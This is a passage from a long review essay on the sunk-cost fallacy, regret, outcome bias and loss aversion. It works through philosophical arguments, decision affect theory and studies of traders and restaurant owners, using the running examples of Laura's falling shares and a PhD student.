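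Kauppinen argues in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* that later events, including what she does now, can change the significance of earlier ones without changing what happened. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Arthur Danto, even a perfect chronicler in 1618 could not have known that the Thirty Years War was beginning, because that depended on how long the war would last.

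Kauppinen doesn't defend every case of honouring sunk costs. He imagines someone who buys a $120 concert ticket and then receives a free ticket for a band she prefers on the same night. He agrees with economists that she should see the band she prefers, but he points out that decision theory alone doesn't explain why, because it requires only that her preferences be consistent. She could consistently prefer using the ticket she bought to seeing a better concert and wasting the one she bought. To call that preference irrational, an economist has to claim that using the ticket does her no good.

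Kauppinen accepts this claim about the concert ticket and concludes that a past investment is sunk only if nothing the person does can noticeably change its value to her. He contrasts the concertgoer with Jerry, a lawyer who has recovered from addiction and must choose between two charity jobs. Both jobs would do equal good and make him equally happy, but in one he would help young people with addictions. Kauppinen thinks Jerry has a reason to take that job, since it would give his worst years a purpose.

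Kauppinen's example is a better case than Nozick's for treating the past as a reason in itself. Kauppinen rules out future benefits by assuming that Jerry will be just as happy either way, and even imagines a pill that would make him forget. The example may show that the past can be a reason to choose one of two equally good futures over the other, but it doesn't show how much worse a future a person should accept for the sake of the past.

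Portmore, in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, comes closer to giving past costs weight. He argues that achieving a goal adds more to a person's welfare the more she has sacrificed for it, as distinct from how hard she worked. On this view, a novelist who gave up a good career to write her book gains more from finishing it than one who had nothing better to do. The danger is that each new sacrifice makes success look more valuable, which seems to justify the next one. The novelist also has to allow for the chance that she won't finish, because her sacrifices add value only to goals she achieves.

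Weatherson's main worry is that Kelly, who usually writes about "sacrifices", doesn't say enough about which past efforts are worth redeeming. Weatherson gives the example of the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear that he wouldn't justify his $5 million salary. Nobody would say that the team should have kept losing to redeem the money it had spent on him.

Unless it has limits, the argument that continuing can redeem past sacrifices could excuse almost any waste, and it would seem most persuasive where people had lost the most. Doody mentions the familiar plea to continue an unwinnable war so that the dead will not have died in vain. On Kelly's premises, continuing redeems a sacrifice only if the goal is valuable and there is a real chance of reaching it. This rules out the worst cases, such as the unwinnable war, where further deaths would redeem nothing.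 But people can also change their goals. Marginal Revolution quotes an observation Kelly takes from Gilbert Harman, that people often adopt new aims to make their past efforts look useful.

Liu (2024) argues in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance* that past effort isn't redeemed merely by causing something good, either. If Laura's losses on her shares force her to move to a cheaper flat and she falls in love with a neighbour, the losses helped to cause her happiness, but it would be odd to say this made the shares worth buying.

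Kelly's argument gives Laura little reason to keep her shares. Her goal was to make money, and a £200 profit from the index fund would be worth exactly as much to her as a £200 recovery in the shares. The student, however, can make his five years part of a completed piece of research only by finishing the thesis. That is a real reason to finish if the research is worth doing, though it could hardly justify another five years.

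### Hiding a mistake

Doody's own argument starts by comparing an opera ticket with a raincoat. Someone who has paid $100 for the opera may feel he ought to go even if he would now rather stay home. But someone who rents an expensive raincoat for a camping trip and gets perfect weather feels no pressure to wear it. Both have wasted their money, so a dislike of waste doesn't easily explain the difference.

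According to Doody, going to the opera can hide a mistake, while wearing a raincoat in the sun draws attention to one. Other people can't see whether a man feels like going to the opera, but they can all see the weather. The argument has four premises:

1. People rely on others to cooperate with them, so they benefit from seeming predictable and competent.
2. Ending up worse off than an earlier choice would have left them suggests that they are fickle or made a bad bet.
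3. Continuing sometimes hides this, while stopping reveals it.
4. Because hiding such things has been so useful, people have come to want a flattering and believable life story for its own sake, much as they enjoy sweet food apart from the calories.

Doody concludes that it can be reasonable to satisfy this desire by honouring sunk costs, as long as nothing else outweighs it. He accepts that a bad result doesn't prove bad judgement, but other people rarely know how well someone weighed the odds, so they may hold a loss against that person.

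The first three premises describe a future benefit, which the standard rule already takes into account. The fourth is meant to avoid this, but explaining where a desire came from doesn't show how much weight it deserves. For example, it is reasonable to enjoy sweet food but unwise to eat so much that you become ill. A person who believes her own flattering story may also learn nothing from her mistake.

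Doody considers the objection that someone who goes to the opera to look good isn't honouring sunk costs. On this view, if unused tickets exploded, people would have an excellent reason to go, but one unrelated to what they had paid. He replies that appearances are different, because having paid for the ticket makes staying home look like a mistake. He argues that if the fallacy is defined too narrowly to include this, almost nobody commits it. That is a fair point about the word "fallacy", but it doesn't help people decide how much money to spend on keeping up appearances.

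As evidence, Doody cites studies in which the sunk-cost effect shrank when everyone could see that investing more would be worse than never having started. This fits his theory, since people had nothing left to hide. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that people stop when they clearly understand that continuing will cost them more.

He concedes that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone who mainly wants to make money. That covers most investments, including Laura's. Her loss is also hard to hide, because anyone can look up the share price, though she could still claim that she had always planned to hold for ten years. The argument works better for the student, since a future employer might take quitting as a sign that he gives up easily. But an employer may be more impressed by a decisive move to law school than by a PhD that took twelve years. The argument is least convincing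 for a manager, because she would be using the owners' money to protect her own story.

### Stability

*Choices without preferences*, by Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025), defends persistence without appealing to waste or reputation. It argues that people's preferences are often incomplete, so a person may not prefer either option and yet not find them equally good. She still has to choose, and sticking with an earlier choice can be a sensible policy for doing so.

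Suppose a woman can't say whether a teaching job or a law job would be better for her, even if the law job pays £2,000 more or less. She leaves a law job paying £52,000 to teach, then leaves teaching for a law job paying £50,000. Each move seems acceptable, but she is back in law, earning £2,000 a year less. If her policy had been to stay in a job unless another was clearly better, she would have kept the first one and avoided the trouble of changing jobs twice.

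The argument is strong, but it applies only when neither option is clearly better. Stability is no reason to finish software that will earn less than it costs to complete. The argument also depends more on the earlier choice than on the money spent. A person who chose teaching yesterday and has spent nothing has much the same reason to avoid going back and forth as one who has spent £10,000 on training. So the argument doesn't explain why spending more should make anyone more determined to continue.

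IESE Insight's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* presents Müller-Trede's case to managers with examples of persistence that paid off. John le Carré's first two novels sold modestly before his third became a bestseller. Apple's Lisa, a $10,000 computer launched in 1983, failed, but the company used its windows, menus and mouse in the Macintosh a year later. Both examples were chosen with hindsight, and many other novelists' third books also sold modestly. Reusing parts of the Lisa was also a future benefit, so a manager following the standard rule would have counted it.

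Stability is a better reason for the student than for Laura. A life in research and a life in law differ in so many ways that he may be unable to rank them, and hesitating between them every few months could stop him from succeeding at either. The returns on Laura's shares and on the index fund are both in pounds, so they are easier to compare. If she can't tell which is better, keeping the shares at least saves her the trading costs.

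### How much harm the sunk-cost effect does

Gwern concludes that there is little evidence that sunk-cost thinking seriously harms individuals. In one study, people answered sunk-cost questions and completed a 34-item checklist of bad outcomes, such as going bankrupt or missing a flight. The correlation between the two was only 0.13 after adjusting for decision-making style. Another study found that founders put more money into their struggling companies, but only for a year or two, and didn't show that this left them worse off. A study that found basketball teams overused their early draft picks didn't test whether those teams lost more games.

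This is a useful correction, but much of it rests on an absence of evidence. People's answers to one sunk-cost question did little to predict their answers to another, and such unreliable measures can hide a real connection. People also clearly lost money in at least one case, since Augenblick's bidders lost most of what they spent on bids late in an auction.

Gwern makes an exception for large organisations. A 2005 analysis of 20 experiments found larger sunk-cost effects for IT projects than for others, and surveys suggest that 30% to 40% of real IT projects continue to some extent when they should have stopped. Gwern blames this more on politics than on psychology. Concorde survived partly because legal and political obstacles made it hard for either Britain or France to withdraw, and partly because officials had their own reasons to keep it going. If so, explaining sunk costs to those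 officials would have changed little. The LessWrong comment adds that harm confined to large organisations would still be serious, because so much of modern life depends on them.

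## Judging a decision that lost money

Laura has lost £200 whether she keeps her shares or sells them, and she feels bad about it. If she decided well, she has good reason not to blame herself, but she has still lost the money, and other parts of her distress don't depend on how well she chose.

### Pain at the result and blame for the choice

In *Regret, recrimination and rationality*, Sugden (1985) distinguishes wishing one had chosen differently from blaming oneself for the choice. People who see that another option would have paid more may wish they had taken it, however carefully they chose. They blame themselves, which Sugden calls "recrimination", only if they think the choice was wrong given what they knew at the time.

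People can blame themselves even when nothing has gone wrong. Connolly and Reb (2005), in *Regret in Cancer-Related Decisions*, repeat Sugden's example of a guest who drives home drunk from a party, arrives safely, and may later torment himself for having driven. They wonder how many people are this self-critical, because people mostly look for mistakes after a bad result.

Connolly and Zeelenberg (2002), in *Regret in Decision Making*, based *decision justification theory* on a similar distinction. In their theory, regret has two components: comparing the result with something better, and blaming oneself for a poor choice. The less justified a decision seems after a bad result, the more people regret it.

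Connolly and Reb also distinguish regret about the option chosen from regret about the decision process. Laura might regret buying shares in that company, or she might think the company was a reasonable choice but regret choosing it in ten minutes.

| What hurts | Laura's case | Can a sound decision remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The loss | She has £200 less than she paid | No |
| Disappointment | The shares might have stayed at £1,300 | No |
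| Comparison with the rejected option | The fund would have left her £300 better off | No |
| Blame for the option | "I should have known not to buy them" | Yes, if she had good reasons |
| Blame for the process | "I didn't even read the accounts" | Yes, if she took proper care |

In one study that Connolly and Reb describe, people read about students who all ended up in a mediocre class. The readers expected a student who had started in an excellent class to feel considerable regret even if a computer had moved her, and more if she had chosen to move. The extra regret fits the idea that self-blame adds to the pain of a bad result. But a strict definition says that regret comes from comparing choices and disappointment from comparing luck, so a student moved by a computer could only be disappointed. Connolly and Reb know of only one direct test of this distinction, and the results didn't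 support it.

Reb and Connolly (2007), in *The Effects of Action, Normality, and Decision Carefulness on Anticipated Regret*, tested how much a careful decision reduces the regret people expect after a bad outcome. They asked 180 American students to imagine being a mother whose child became very ill after she had decided whether to vaccinate. The students expected regret of 5.64 on a scale from 0 to 10 if she had consulted doctors and thought hard, and 7.67 if she had done neither. Among 190 students in Singapore, the figures were 7.03 and 8.08. Care therefore reduced expected regret by only about a quarter in the American sample and an eighth in the Singaporean one.

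These were predictions about a sick child, and losing money may be different. Reb and Connolly argue that deciding carefully reduces regret by making the decision seem more justified. But in these two samples, they measured justification by asking about self-blame, which they count as part of regret, so some of the link between justification and regret comes from the overlap between the two measures.

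### Why the same loss can hurt more or less

*Decision affect theory* deals with the pain of the result. It predicts how a person will feel from what she got, how likely she thought it was, and what she might have got instead. For a gamble with possible results A and B, the feeling after A is

*R*(A) = *J*[*u*(A) + *d*(*u*(A) − *u*(B)) × (1 − *s*(A))].

Here *u*(A) and *u*(B) are the utilities of the two results, and *s*(A) is the probability the person gave to A. The function *d* turns the difference between the results into disappointment if A is worse and elation if A is better. Multiplying by 1 − *s*(A) makes this feeling stronger when A was unlikely. *J* converts the total into a rating.

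Suppose that each pound is worth one unit and *d* is half the difference. (The half is invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) A player who loses £100 when she could have won £200 is £300 short, so *d* is −150. How bad the loss feels, before *J* converts it to a rating, depends on how likely she thought it was:

| Believed chance of losing | Feeling after losing £100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | −100 − 150 × 0.1 = −115 |
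| 50% | −100 − 150 × 0.5 = −175 |
| 10% | −100 − 150 × 0.9 = −235 |

A bet that wins nine times in ten is better than a coin toss at the same stakes, but the theory predicts that losing it hurts more. The bettor is more disappointed because she had a better chance of winning, even though she has less reason to blame herself.

In *Decision Affect Theory* (1997), Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues tested the theory on 67 Berkeley students. A spinner on a pie chart decided whether each student won money, lost money or got nothing, and the student then rated her feelings from −50 (extremely disappointed) to 50 (extremely elated). Students rated a $56.70 loss −35 on average when it had been very likely and −45 when it had been unlikely. They rated a win of the same amount 36 on average when it had been likely and 46 when it had been unlikely. An unexpected loss of $17.50 even felt worse than an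 expected loss of $31.50.

A second experiment, with 47 students, varied the other possible result. When the chances were even, students' feelings about losing $8 averaged +3 if they could have lost $32 instead, and −26 if they could have won $32. Their feelings about winning $8 averaged +26 if they could have lost $32 but 0 if they could have won $32, so students could feel slightly better about losing $8 than about winning it. The researchers estimated that getting the worse of two results lowered students' feelings about 1.4 times as much as getting the better one raised them.

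The theory explained more than 99% of the variation in average ratings, but in the first experiment it used 20 adjustable numbers to fit 100 averages, which makes the close fit less impressive. The researchers also told the students in that experiment that they could lose at most $6 overall, so a loss of $56.70 on one spin can't have felt much like losing that amount from a bank account. In the end, the researchers paid every student $6.

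To cover regret, a 1999 version of the theory adds a comparison with the rejected option. If that option paid C, the extra term is

*r*(*u*(A) − *u*(C)) × (1 − *s*(A) × *s*(C)),

where *r* works like *d*, and the second factor is the chance that this particular pair of results would not occur, if the two gambles are independent.

Suppose the player could choose between two separate coins, both offering the recurring bet, and the one she picks loses. If the other coin also loses, the regret term is zero and her feeling stays at −175. If the other coin wins, she ends up £300 worse off than if she had picked it. With *r* also set at half the difference, the regret term is −150 × ¾ = −112.5, and her total falls to −287.5. She made the same choice and lost the same £100 in both cases.

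In *Choice and the Relative Pleasure of Consequences*, Mellers (2000) instead gives the second factor as (1 − *s*(A)) × (1 − *s*(C)). That can't be right in general, because the factor would be zero whenever C is certain, so nobody would ever regret turning down a sure thing.

Mellers reports that losing $8 was very painful when both the other outcome of the chosen gamble and the rejected gamble would have won $32, but slightly pleasant when both would have lost $32. Regret was usually stronger than disappointment. She suggests this may be because people control which gamble they choose but not how it turns out.

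Overconfidence makes losses hurt more. In a spelling test that Mellers describes, people rated their confidence in each answer before learning whether it was right. Mistakes felt worse when they had been confident, and correct answers felt slightly better when they had been doubtful. So someone who thinks her shares have a 90% chance of beating the fund, when the real chance is 60%, will enjoy success less and feel worse about failure. An accurate forecast can reduce disappointment as well as self-blame. Deliberate pessimism might reduce them further, but it would also lead her to refuse good investments.

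### Regret in the brain

If regret and disappointment come from different comparisons, brain damage might affect one and spare the other. In 2004 Nathalie Camille and colleagues compared 18 healthy people with five patients who had damage to the *orbitofrontal cortex*, the part of the brain just above the eye sockets. Participants chose between two wheels of fortune and sometimes saw what the rejected wheel would have paid. Healthy people felt worse when the rejected wheel would have paid more, and they learned to make choices that avoided this feeling. The patients were pleased to win and unhappy to lose, but they didn't report regret or learn to avoid it.

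The following year, Giorgio Coricelli and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 healthy people during a similar game. The more the rejected gamble outdid the chosen one, the more active the *medial* orbitofrontal cortex (the part nearest the midline) became. The anterior cingulate cortex and the hippocampus also became more active. As the game went on, people increasingly avoided choices they might regret, and a similar pattern of activity appeared just before they chose.

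Five patients and 15 scans are not much evidence, and a later study complicates the findings. In 2014 Sara Levens and colleagues, including Mellers, tested patients with damage to different parts of this area. Those with damage near the midline still felt worse when the rejected gamble had paid more, which the researchers had not expected. Patients with damage further to the side did not feel worse. Activity near the midline may therefore accompany regret without being necessary for it.

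These experiments measured how people reacted to what the rejected gamble paid. They did not measure whether people thought they had chosen badly, so they are better evidence about how people compare results than about self-blame.

### Acting and doing nothing

In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky described two investors, Paul and George. Paul owned shares in company A and decided against switching to company B. George owned shares in company B and switched to company A. Each then found that he would have been $1,200 better off with company B. According to Connolly and Reb, 92% of people thought George, who had switched, would feel more regret.

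Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people find it easier to imagine not doing something they did than doing something they didn't. Later researchers replicated the result, but it depends heavily on how the question is asked. Esade's *Do we really feel stronger emotions when we act?* summarises seven experiments by Ioannis Evangelidis and Manissa Gunadi. When people had to say which of two characters felt more strongly, they tended to pick the one who had acted. When they could also answer that both felt the same, a majority usually did. Most also gave the characters similar ratings when they rated each one separately. In six of the seven experiments, only a minority consistently thought that acting led to stronger feelings.

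The 92% who chose the same investor had to pick one, so some of them may have thought the difference was unimportant. Both the original question and the newer experiments are about other people's feelings, and Paul and George themselves might see things differently.

Whether action seems regrettable also depends on whether there was a reason to act. Connolly and Reb describe a study of a football coach whose team loses after he has either changed the players or kept them. People expected him to regret a change more if the team had been winning, and to regret keeping the same players more if it had been losing. In another study, people who read about an investor described as a bold risk-taker expected him to regret inaction more than action. This fits decision justification theory, in which a choice that is out of character is harder to justify.

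*Decision avoidance and post-decision regret* (Han, Quadflieg and Ludwig, 2023) combined 59 estimates from 13 papers of how avoiding a decision affects regret. Keeping things as they were reduced regret by about 0.45 standard deviations, but the effect of not acting was unclear.

The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in the 1990s that people regret actions more at first and missed opportunities more in the long run. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* lists one replication, from 2022. Three of its studies found this shift, though more weakly than the original, and another did not.

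Holding her shares in the autumn might have felt safer to Laura than selling, because it kept things as they were. But after bad news about the company, she would have needed to justify holding as much as selling.

### How the result distorts the judgement

Self-blame can only teach her something if it depends on how good the decision was, and people are poor judges of that once they know the result. Baron and Hershey found that people rate a decision lower when it turns out badly, a tendency called *outcome bias*. In the first of their 1988 experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions, such as a doctor's choice to go ahead with a heart operation that could relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills a small percentage of patients.

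Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 692 people online and again found outcome bias. It appeared even among people who said results shouldn't count when judging a decision. So Laura can't expect to judge her purchase fairly just by telling herself to ignore the £200.

Memory makes it harder to judge a decision that lost money. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that knowing how an event turned out makes people think it was more predictable. By December, Laura may remember having doubts in January that she never had. She may then blame herself for ignoring information that looks like a warning only now that she knows about the loss.

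### A procedure for reviewing a loss

Laura can make the review fairer by preparing for it before she knows the result.

1. Before buying, she writes down her options, her reasons, the probability of each main result, how much she can afford to lose, and what she has and hasn't checked.
2. At the review, she judges that record before considering the result, and writes down her verdict. Better still, she shows the record to a friend who doesn't know what happened to the shares.
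3. Only then does she ask what the result teaches her, and whether to do anything differently next time.

Suppose that in her January note she gives the shares a 60% chance of beating the index fund over the year, because the company's sales have grown for three years. She can afford to lose £400 and hasn't read the annual report.

The friend might say that 60% sounds reasonable and the stake is affordable, but that Laura should have spent an hour reading the report. In December, Laura reads it and finds that one customer accounted for half the company's sales. If the shares fell because that customer left, reading the report earlier might have saved her £200. If they fell because a factory burned down, skipping the report was still careless, but it didn't cause the loss. Either way, reading the next company's report before she buys is more useful than deciding she is hopeless with money.

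An investor should review her gains in the same way as her losses. A player who stakes her rent on a coin toss has decided badly even if she wins. People rarely question a decision that has worked, so an investor who reviews only her losses could keep making the same careless purchase for years while prices are rising.

The procedure is meant to make the judgement more accurate, and it won't always make her feel better. If the record shows a reckless purchase, she has good reason to blame herself. If it shows a careful one, she may feel somewhat less regret, judging by Reb and Connolly's figures, but she shouldn't take any remaining pain as a sign that the review missed a mistake.

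### When a loss is evidence of a bad decision

A player who loses a bet on a fair coin learns nothing from the loss about whether she should have taken the bet, because she already knew the odds. Investors have to estimate the odds, so their results can show that the estimates were wrong. A loss is stronger evidence of a bad decision when bad decisions lead to such losses much more often than good ones do.

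Suppose Laura thinks she is equally likely to be a good judge of companies, whose choices do worse than the fund 40% of the time, or a poor judge, whose choices do worse 60% of the time. After one bad year, the probability that she is a poor judge rises from 50% to

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%.

That is a small change. But if she picks five companies and all of them do worse than the fund, the probability rises to about 88%, provided the five results are independent. If all five are airlines and fuel prices doubled, she has learned much less about her judgement of companies, though she has learned something about the risk of putting all her money into airlines.

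A failed forecast is also stronger evidence of overconfidence when the investor was very sure of it. If she gave the shares a 95% chance of beating the fund, she expected them to fail only one time in twenty. Suppose that, before taking the failure into account, she thinks the real chance is equally likely to have been 95% or 50%. Failure is ten times as likely at 50% as at 95%, so the probability that she was overconfident rises from 50% to about 91%. If she had said 60% instead of 95%, the same calculation would raise it only to about 56%.

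She can learn more from how she lost the money than from how much she lost. If the shares fell for a reason on her list of risks, she may have been unlucky. If they fell because of a debt that anyone could have found in the accounts, she probably made a mistake. If she lost £700 after writing that she could lose at most £400, she misunderstood the risk, even if buying the shares was otherwise a good idea.

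Results matter more when an investor is judging someone whose reasons she can't see. Baron and Hershey's students knew the odds, so the result gave them little reason to change their ratings of the decision. A client who knows nothing about how her fund manager chooses shares has to rely partly on the returns. One year below the index is weak evidence, but she can ask for the reasons the manager wrote down before the year began. If the manager never wrote any down, she has a reason to doubt how the manager makes decisions.

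## What skill, experience and training change

A fund manager makes far more bets and takes far more losses than Laura does, so comparing professionals with other people may show whether practice changes how people respond to losing money. Professionals might give losses less weight when they choose, which would lower their λ, or they might feel a loss less strongly when it happens. They might also feel it as strongly as anyone but not let it affect what they do next. Evidence about one of these changes doesn't show whether the others occur, because a trader could accept the £200 toss without hesitation, feel sick when she loses, and still make her next trade as planned.

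### How heavily professionals weigh losses

In an experiment published in 2013, private bankers and fund managers were loss averse, but less so than people usually are in laboratory studies. A substantial minority focused on gains and largely ignored losses. The researchers thought this resembled the behaviour that had caused the financial crisis, so weak loss aversion isn't necessarily a sign of skill.

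In a larger study, *Behavioral risk profiling*, Van Dolder and Vandenbroucke (2024) compared λ among 1,040 employees and 339 clients of a Belgian bank and 3,401 investment clients of its Irish subsidiary. They used a method that Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues had first tried on students.

The method takes three steps, illustrated here with the recurring toss. The researchers first find the certain gain that a person considers as good as an even chance of £200 or nothing, say £80. They then find the loss at which she is indifferent between taking and declining the toss, say £100. Finally, they find the certain loss that she considers as bad as an even chance of losing that £100 or nothing, say £50. Because she is indifferent to the toss, her half chance of winning £200 and her half chance of losing £100 cancel out. A certain gain of £80 and a certain loss of £50 must therefore cancel out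 too, so her λ is 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6. Dividing £200 by £100 would give 2, but that ignores how people over- or underweight a 50% chance.

| Group | People | Median λ | Loss averse | Loss tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch students, original experiment | 71 | 1.88 | 79% | 17% |
| Belgian bank, clients | 339 | 1.20 | 59% | 33% |
| Belgian bank, employees | 1,040 | 1.59 | 64% | 32% |
| Irish subsidiary, clients | 3,401 | 1.88 | 72% | 26% |

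The Belgian employees were more loss averse than the clients, who answered the same questions. Education seems to explain most of this. About 93% of the employees had higher education, compared with 67% of the clients. After accounting for education, the remaining difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from zero. For a 40-year-old female client with €1,000 to invest, the predicted λ was 1.57 with higher education and 1.10 without. This fits Chapman and colleagues' finding that people with higher cognitive ability tend to be more loss averse.

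The bank invited employees in any job through its intranet, so the result is weak evidence about people who take financial risks for a living. The Belgian version also looked like a game and had no consequences. In Ireland, clients' answers affected the investment advice they received, and people who considered larger sums were more loss averse.

Other comparisons, including the surveys by Mrkva and colleagues, suggest that experience lowers λ. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge conclude that experience reduces loss aversion without eliminating it. It is less clear that a lower λ makes professionals better at their jobs. Van Dolder and Vandenbroucke cite a study by Farago and colleagues that found no clear relationship between fund managers' loss aversion and their funds' performance, though the rules a fund must follow may limit the influence of its manager's own preferences.

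Restaurant owners and managers with more experience were more loss averse. Emami Namini and Kapoor, in *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* (2026), report interviews with 107 of them in Rotterdam and Utrecht, who had worked in the industry for 12 years on average. The interviewers used the same three steps, but asked about businesses with an equal chance of making €200,000 or losing a large sum. The median λ was 1.57. A few extreme answers, one of which implied a λ of 260, raised the mean to 10.1.

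λ was about 2% higher for each extra year of experience. By the same estimate, doubling the experience of someone with the median λ would raise her λ from 1.57 to about 1.9. The recurring toss would be worth about +5 to her instead of about +22, so she would still accept it. Experience explained only about 5% of the variation in the researchers' measure. The questions were hypothetical, and Emami Namini and Kapoor acknowledge that the answers may partly reflect a general dislike of risk.

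They also estimated λ from 88,479 observations of when managers at two Canadian restaurants stopped giving waiters new customers, but this is weaker evidence than the interviews. The estimate was 4.2 overall and 9.5 on quiet days, and it comes from dividing the effect of losses by an effect of gains that is indistinguishable from zero. For quiet days, the two published effects have opposite signs, so their ratio is negative and can't be a λ.

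### What traders feel

In *The Psychophysiology of Real-Time Financial Risk Processing* (2002), Andrew Lo and Dmitry Repin attached sensors to ten professional traders while they worked. The traders' skin conductance, which rises with sweating, responded to sudden market events, and changes in their pulse were related to how much prices were moving. Even the most experienced traders reacted. But the bank employing them kept profits and losses confidential, so the researchers couldn't tell how traders responded to losing money, or whether the calmer ones earned more.

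Singh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time extended psychophysiological analysis of financial risk processing*, measured the bodily reactions of 55 traders at a large financial institution over five days and also concluded that these reactions play a prominent part in the traders' work. Because their measure combined excitement, stress and irritation, a racing pulse shows that a professional isn't indifferent to the market, but not that a loss hurts her. Bodily reactions also don't have to come from earlier losses. In an experiment with non-professional investors, *Do Emotions Benefit Investment Decisions?* found that sweating before a choice didn't depend on how much the person had just won or lost. The researchers tentatively interpret the sweating as a response to uncertainty.

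A later study, *Fear and Greed in Financial Markets* (Lo, Repin and Steenbarger, 2005), included the missing profit figures. Its 80 volunteers were taking a five-week online course for day-traders while trading with their own money. At the end of each trading day, they reported their profit or loss and rated how well 42 adjectives, such as "content", "jittery" and "sluggish", described their mood. Lo and colleagues divided each person's results by how much those results varied from day to day, so that traders wouldn't stand out just because they took bigger risks.

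Traders whose moods rose and fell more with their results did significantly worse, and this was true of reactions to gains as well as losses. Successful traders showed no typical personality profile on a questionnaire.

This may mean strong feelings lead to bad trades. But doing badly may also make people more emotional about each day's result, particularly if they are running out of money. The two explanations are hard to separate because the volunteers rated their moods after they knew how the day had gone.

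Feeling losses less may not always be an advantage either, because the feeling might give people a reason to learn. *Experience Buying and Selling Reduces Financially Costly Biases*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Gregory Samanez-Larkin and colleagues on the *insula*, a part of the brain often associated with pain and negative emotions. People whose insula responded more strongly when they expected a loss were better at learning to avoid losses several months later.

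### What they do after a loss

In 2005 Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway showed that professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade regularly took more risk than usual in the afternoon if they had lost money in the morning. To do so, they bought at higher prices and sold at lower ones than had been available earlier. Prices soon moved back, so their attempts to recover their losses probably cost them money.

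Poker players call a loss of self-control after a bad hand "tilt". Gary Smith, Michael Levere and Robert Kurtzman studied experienced players in high-stakes online games and reported in 2009 that they typically played less cautiously after losing a big pot. The next cards don't depend on the last hand. If a player's usual style is the best one she has, abandoning it because she has just lost will cost her money on average. (It could make sense if her opponents have started to play differently against her, but that is a reason to respond to them, not to the loss.)

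These players and traders may have had a low λ. A person who wants to get back to where she started can take more risk after a loss whatever her λ is, as with Laura's losing shares. So even if a test shows that she isn't loss averse before a bet, she may not behave sensibly after losing one.

Professionals can also handle losses badly for reasons that have little to do with feelings. *Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* (2025) describes an experiment with 237 financial professionals, of whom 34% showed the disposition effect. The main cause seemed to be that they didn't change their beliefs enough when they got new information about an asset. Learning to stay calm wouldn't help an investor who keeps a falling share because she still thinks it is a good one.

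Staying calm may help in other cases, depending on how a person does it. *Emotion regulation* means trying to influence one's own feelings. A trader can do this early, for example by deciding before the market opens that a £10,000 loss is a normal day's result, or she can wait until she is upset and try to hide or suppress the feeling. In interviews with 118 traders at London investment banks, those who mainly regulated their emotions early tended to perform better than those who mainly tried to control them afterwards. The researchers suggest that suppressing a feeling makes it harder to use any information it contains.

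Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues later measured small variations in traders' heart rates, which psychologists use as a rough sign of how well someone is regulating emotion. This sign was stronger in more experienced traders and weaker when markets were volatile, so experienced traders may still feel their losses but manage the feeling better. But both studies compared different traders with one another rather than following the same traders as they gained experience.

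### Who stays in the job

Experts and novices can differ even if nobody changes, because some kinds of people are more likely to quit. Suppose 100 people start work as traders and half of them react strongly to losses. Each year, 30% of the reactive traders leave, but only 10% of the calm ones do. After five years, about 30 calm traders and 8 reactive ones remain, so 78% of the experienced group are calm, compared with 50% of the beginners. An observer might wrongly conclude that trading had taught people to be calm.

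Some cryptocurrency traders interviewed for *Buy High, Sell Low* said they had cut back or stopped after losing money, because they were discouraged or had none left. Others took a break and returned with smaller stakes. But many described an urge to win their money back, and a few compared it to addiction. So the people who cope worst with losses may be the ones who keep trading, at least until their money runs out.

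Employers also choose whom to hire. According to Markets Media, the bank that allowed Lo's research was interested in using sensors to find recruits whose bodies were best suited to taking risks. Traders also differ from other people in more than experience. Thoma, White and colleagues (2015), in *Good Thinking or Gut Feeling?*, found that traders were better at resisting tempting wrong answers to reasoning problems than other bank employees and people outside finance. People who do well on such problems tend to be more loss averse, so traders might have started with a high λ that trading then lowered. A simple comparison of traders with the public could hide that effect.

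The restaurant interviews provide rare direct evidence of selection, which here favoured loss-averse people. *Does loss aversion predict firm survival?* (2025) reports that thirty of the same 107 restaurants had closed five years later. The closure rate was 22% among restaurants whose owner or manager was loss averse and 42% among the rest.

That could produce much of the apparent effect of experience. At the time of the interviews, 74% of the owners and managers were loss averse. If each person's λ stayed the same and their restaurants kept closing at these rates, 79% of the survivors would be loss averse after five years and 84% after ten.

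The difference in closures is uncertain, because the sample was small and the period included the pandemic, when staying open may have brought government support. Survival also does not prove good judgement, because loss-averse owners may have been more reluctant to close a failing restaurant, much as investors hold on to shares that have fallen in value.

People may also differ before they gain any experience of business. *Risk Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (2015) found that entrepreneurs were more willing than managers to risk losses. This doesn't contradict the restaurant results, because people who mind losses less may be more likely to start a business but less likely to keep one going.

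### Practice and instruction

Researchers can avoid much of the selection problem by giving people experience or instructions and measuring the same people before and after. UChicago News' *Trading changes how brain processes selling decisions* (2016) describes one such attempt, which studied the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would pay to buy it. Economists often attribute the effect to loss aversion, since a seller may see giving up the object as a loss.

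In one study, experienced traders had less activity in the insula when they sold things than inexperienced traders did. The researchers then paid people with little trading experience to trade objects on eBay for two months, and activity in the same area fell. This is better evidence that practice reduces the activity than any comparison of experts with novices. But the insula is active in many situations, so less activity there doesn't prove that selling hurt less. Two months of selling objects may also do little to prepare people for a fall in their savings.

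Instructions can work much faster. In 2009 Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues asked people to choose between bets and guaranteed amounts, with instructions either to consider each choice on its own or to treat it as one of many, as a trader with a portfolio might. Thinking like a trader lowered their λ and reduced how much more they sweated in response to losses than to gains. *Thinking Like A Trader* (2019), a summary of this series of studies, adds that the brain activity associated with loss aversion also fell.

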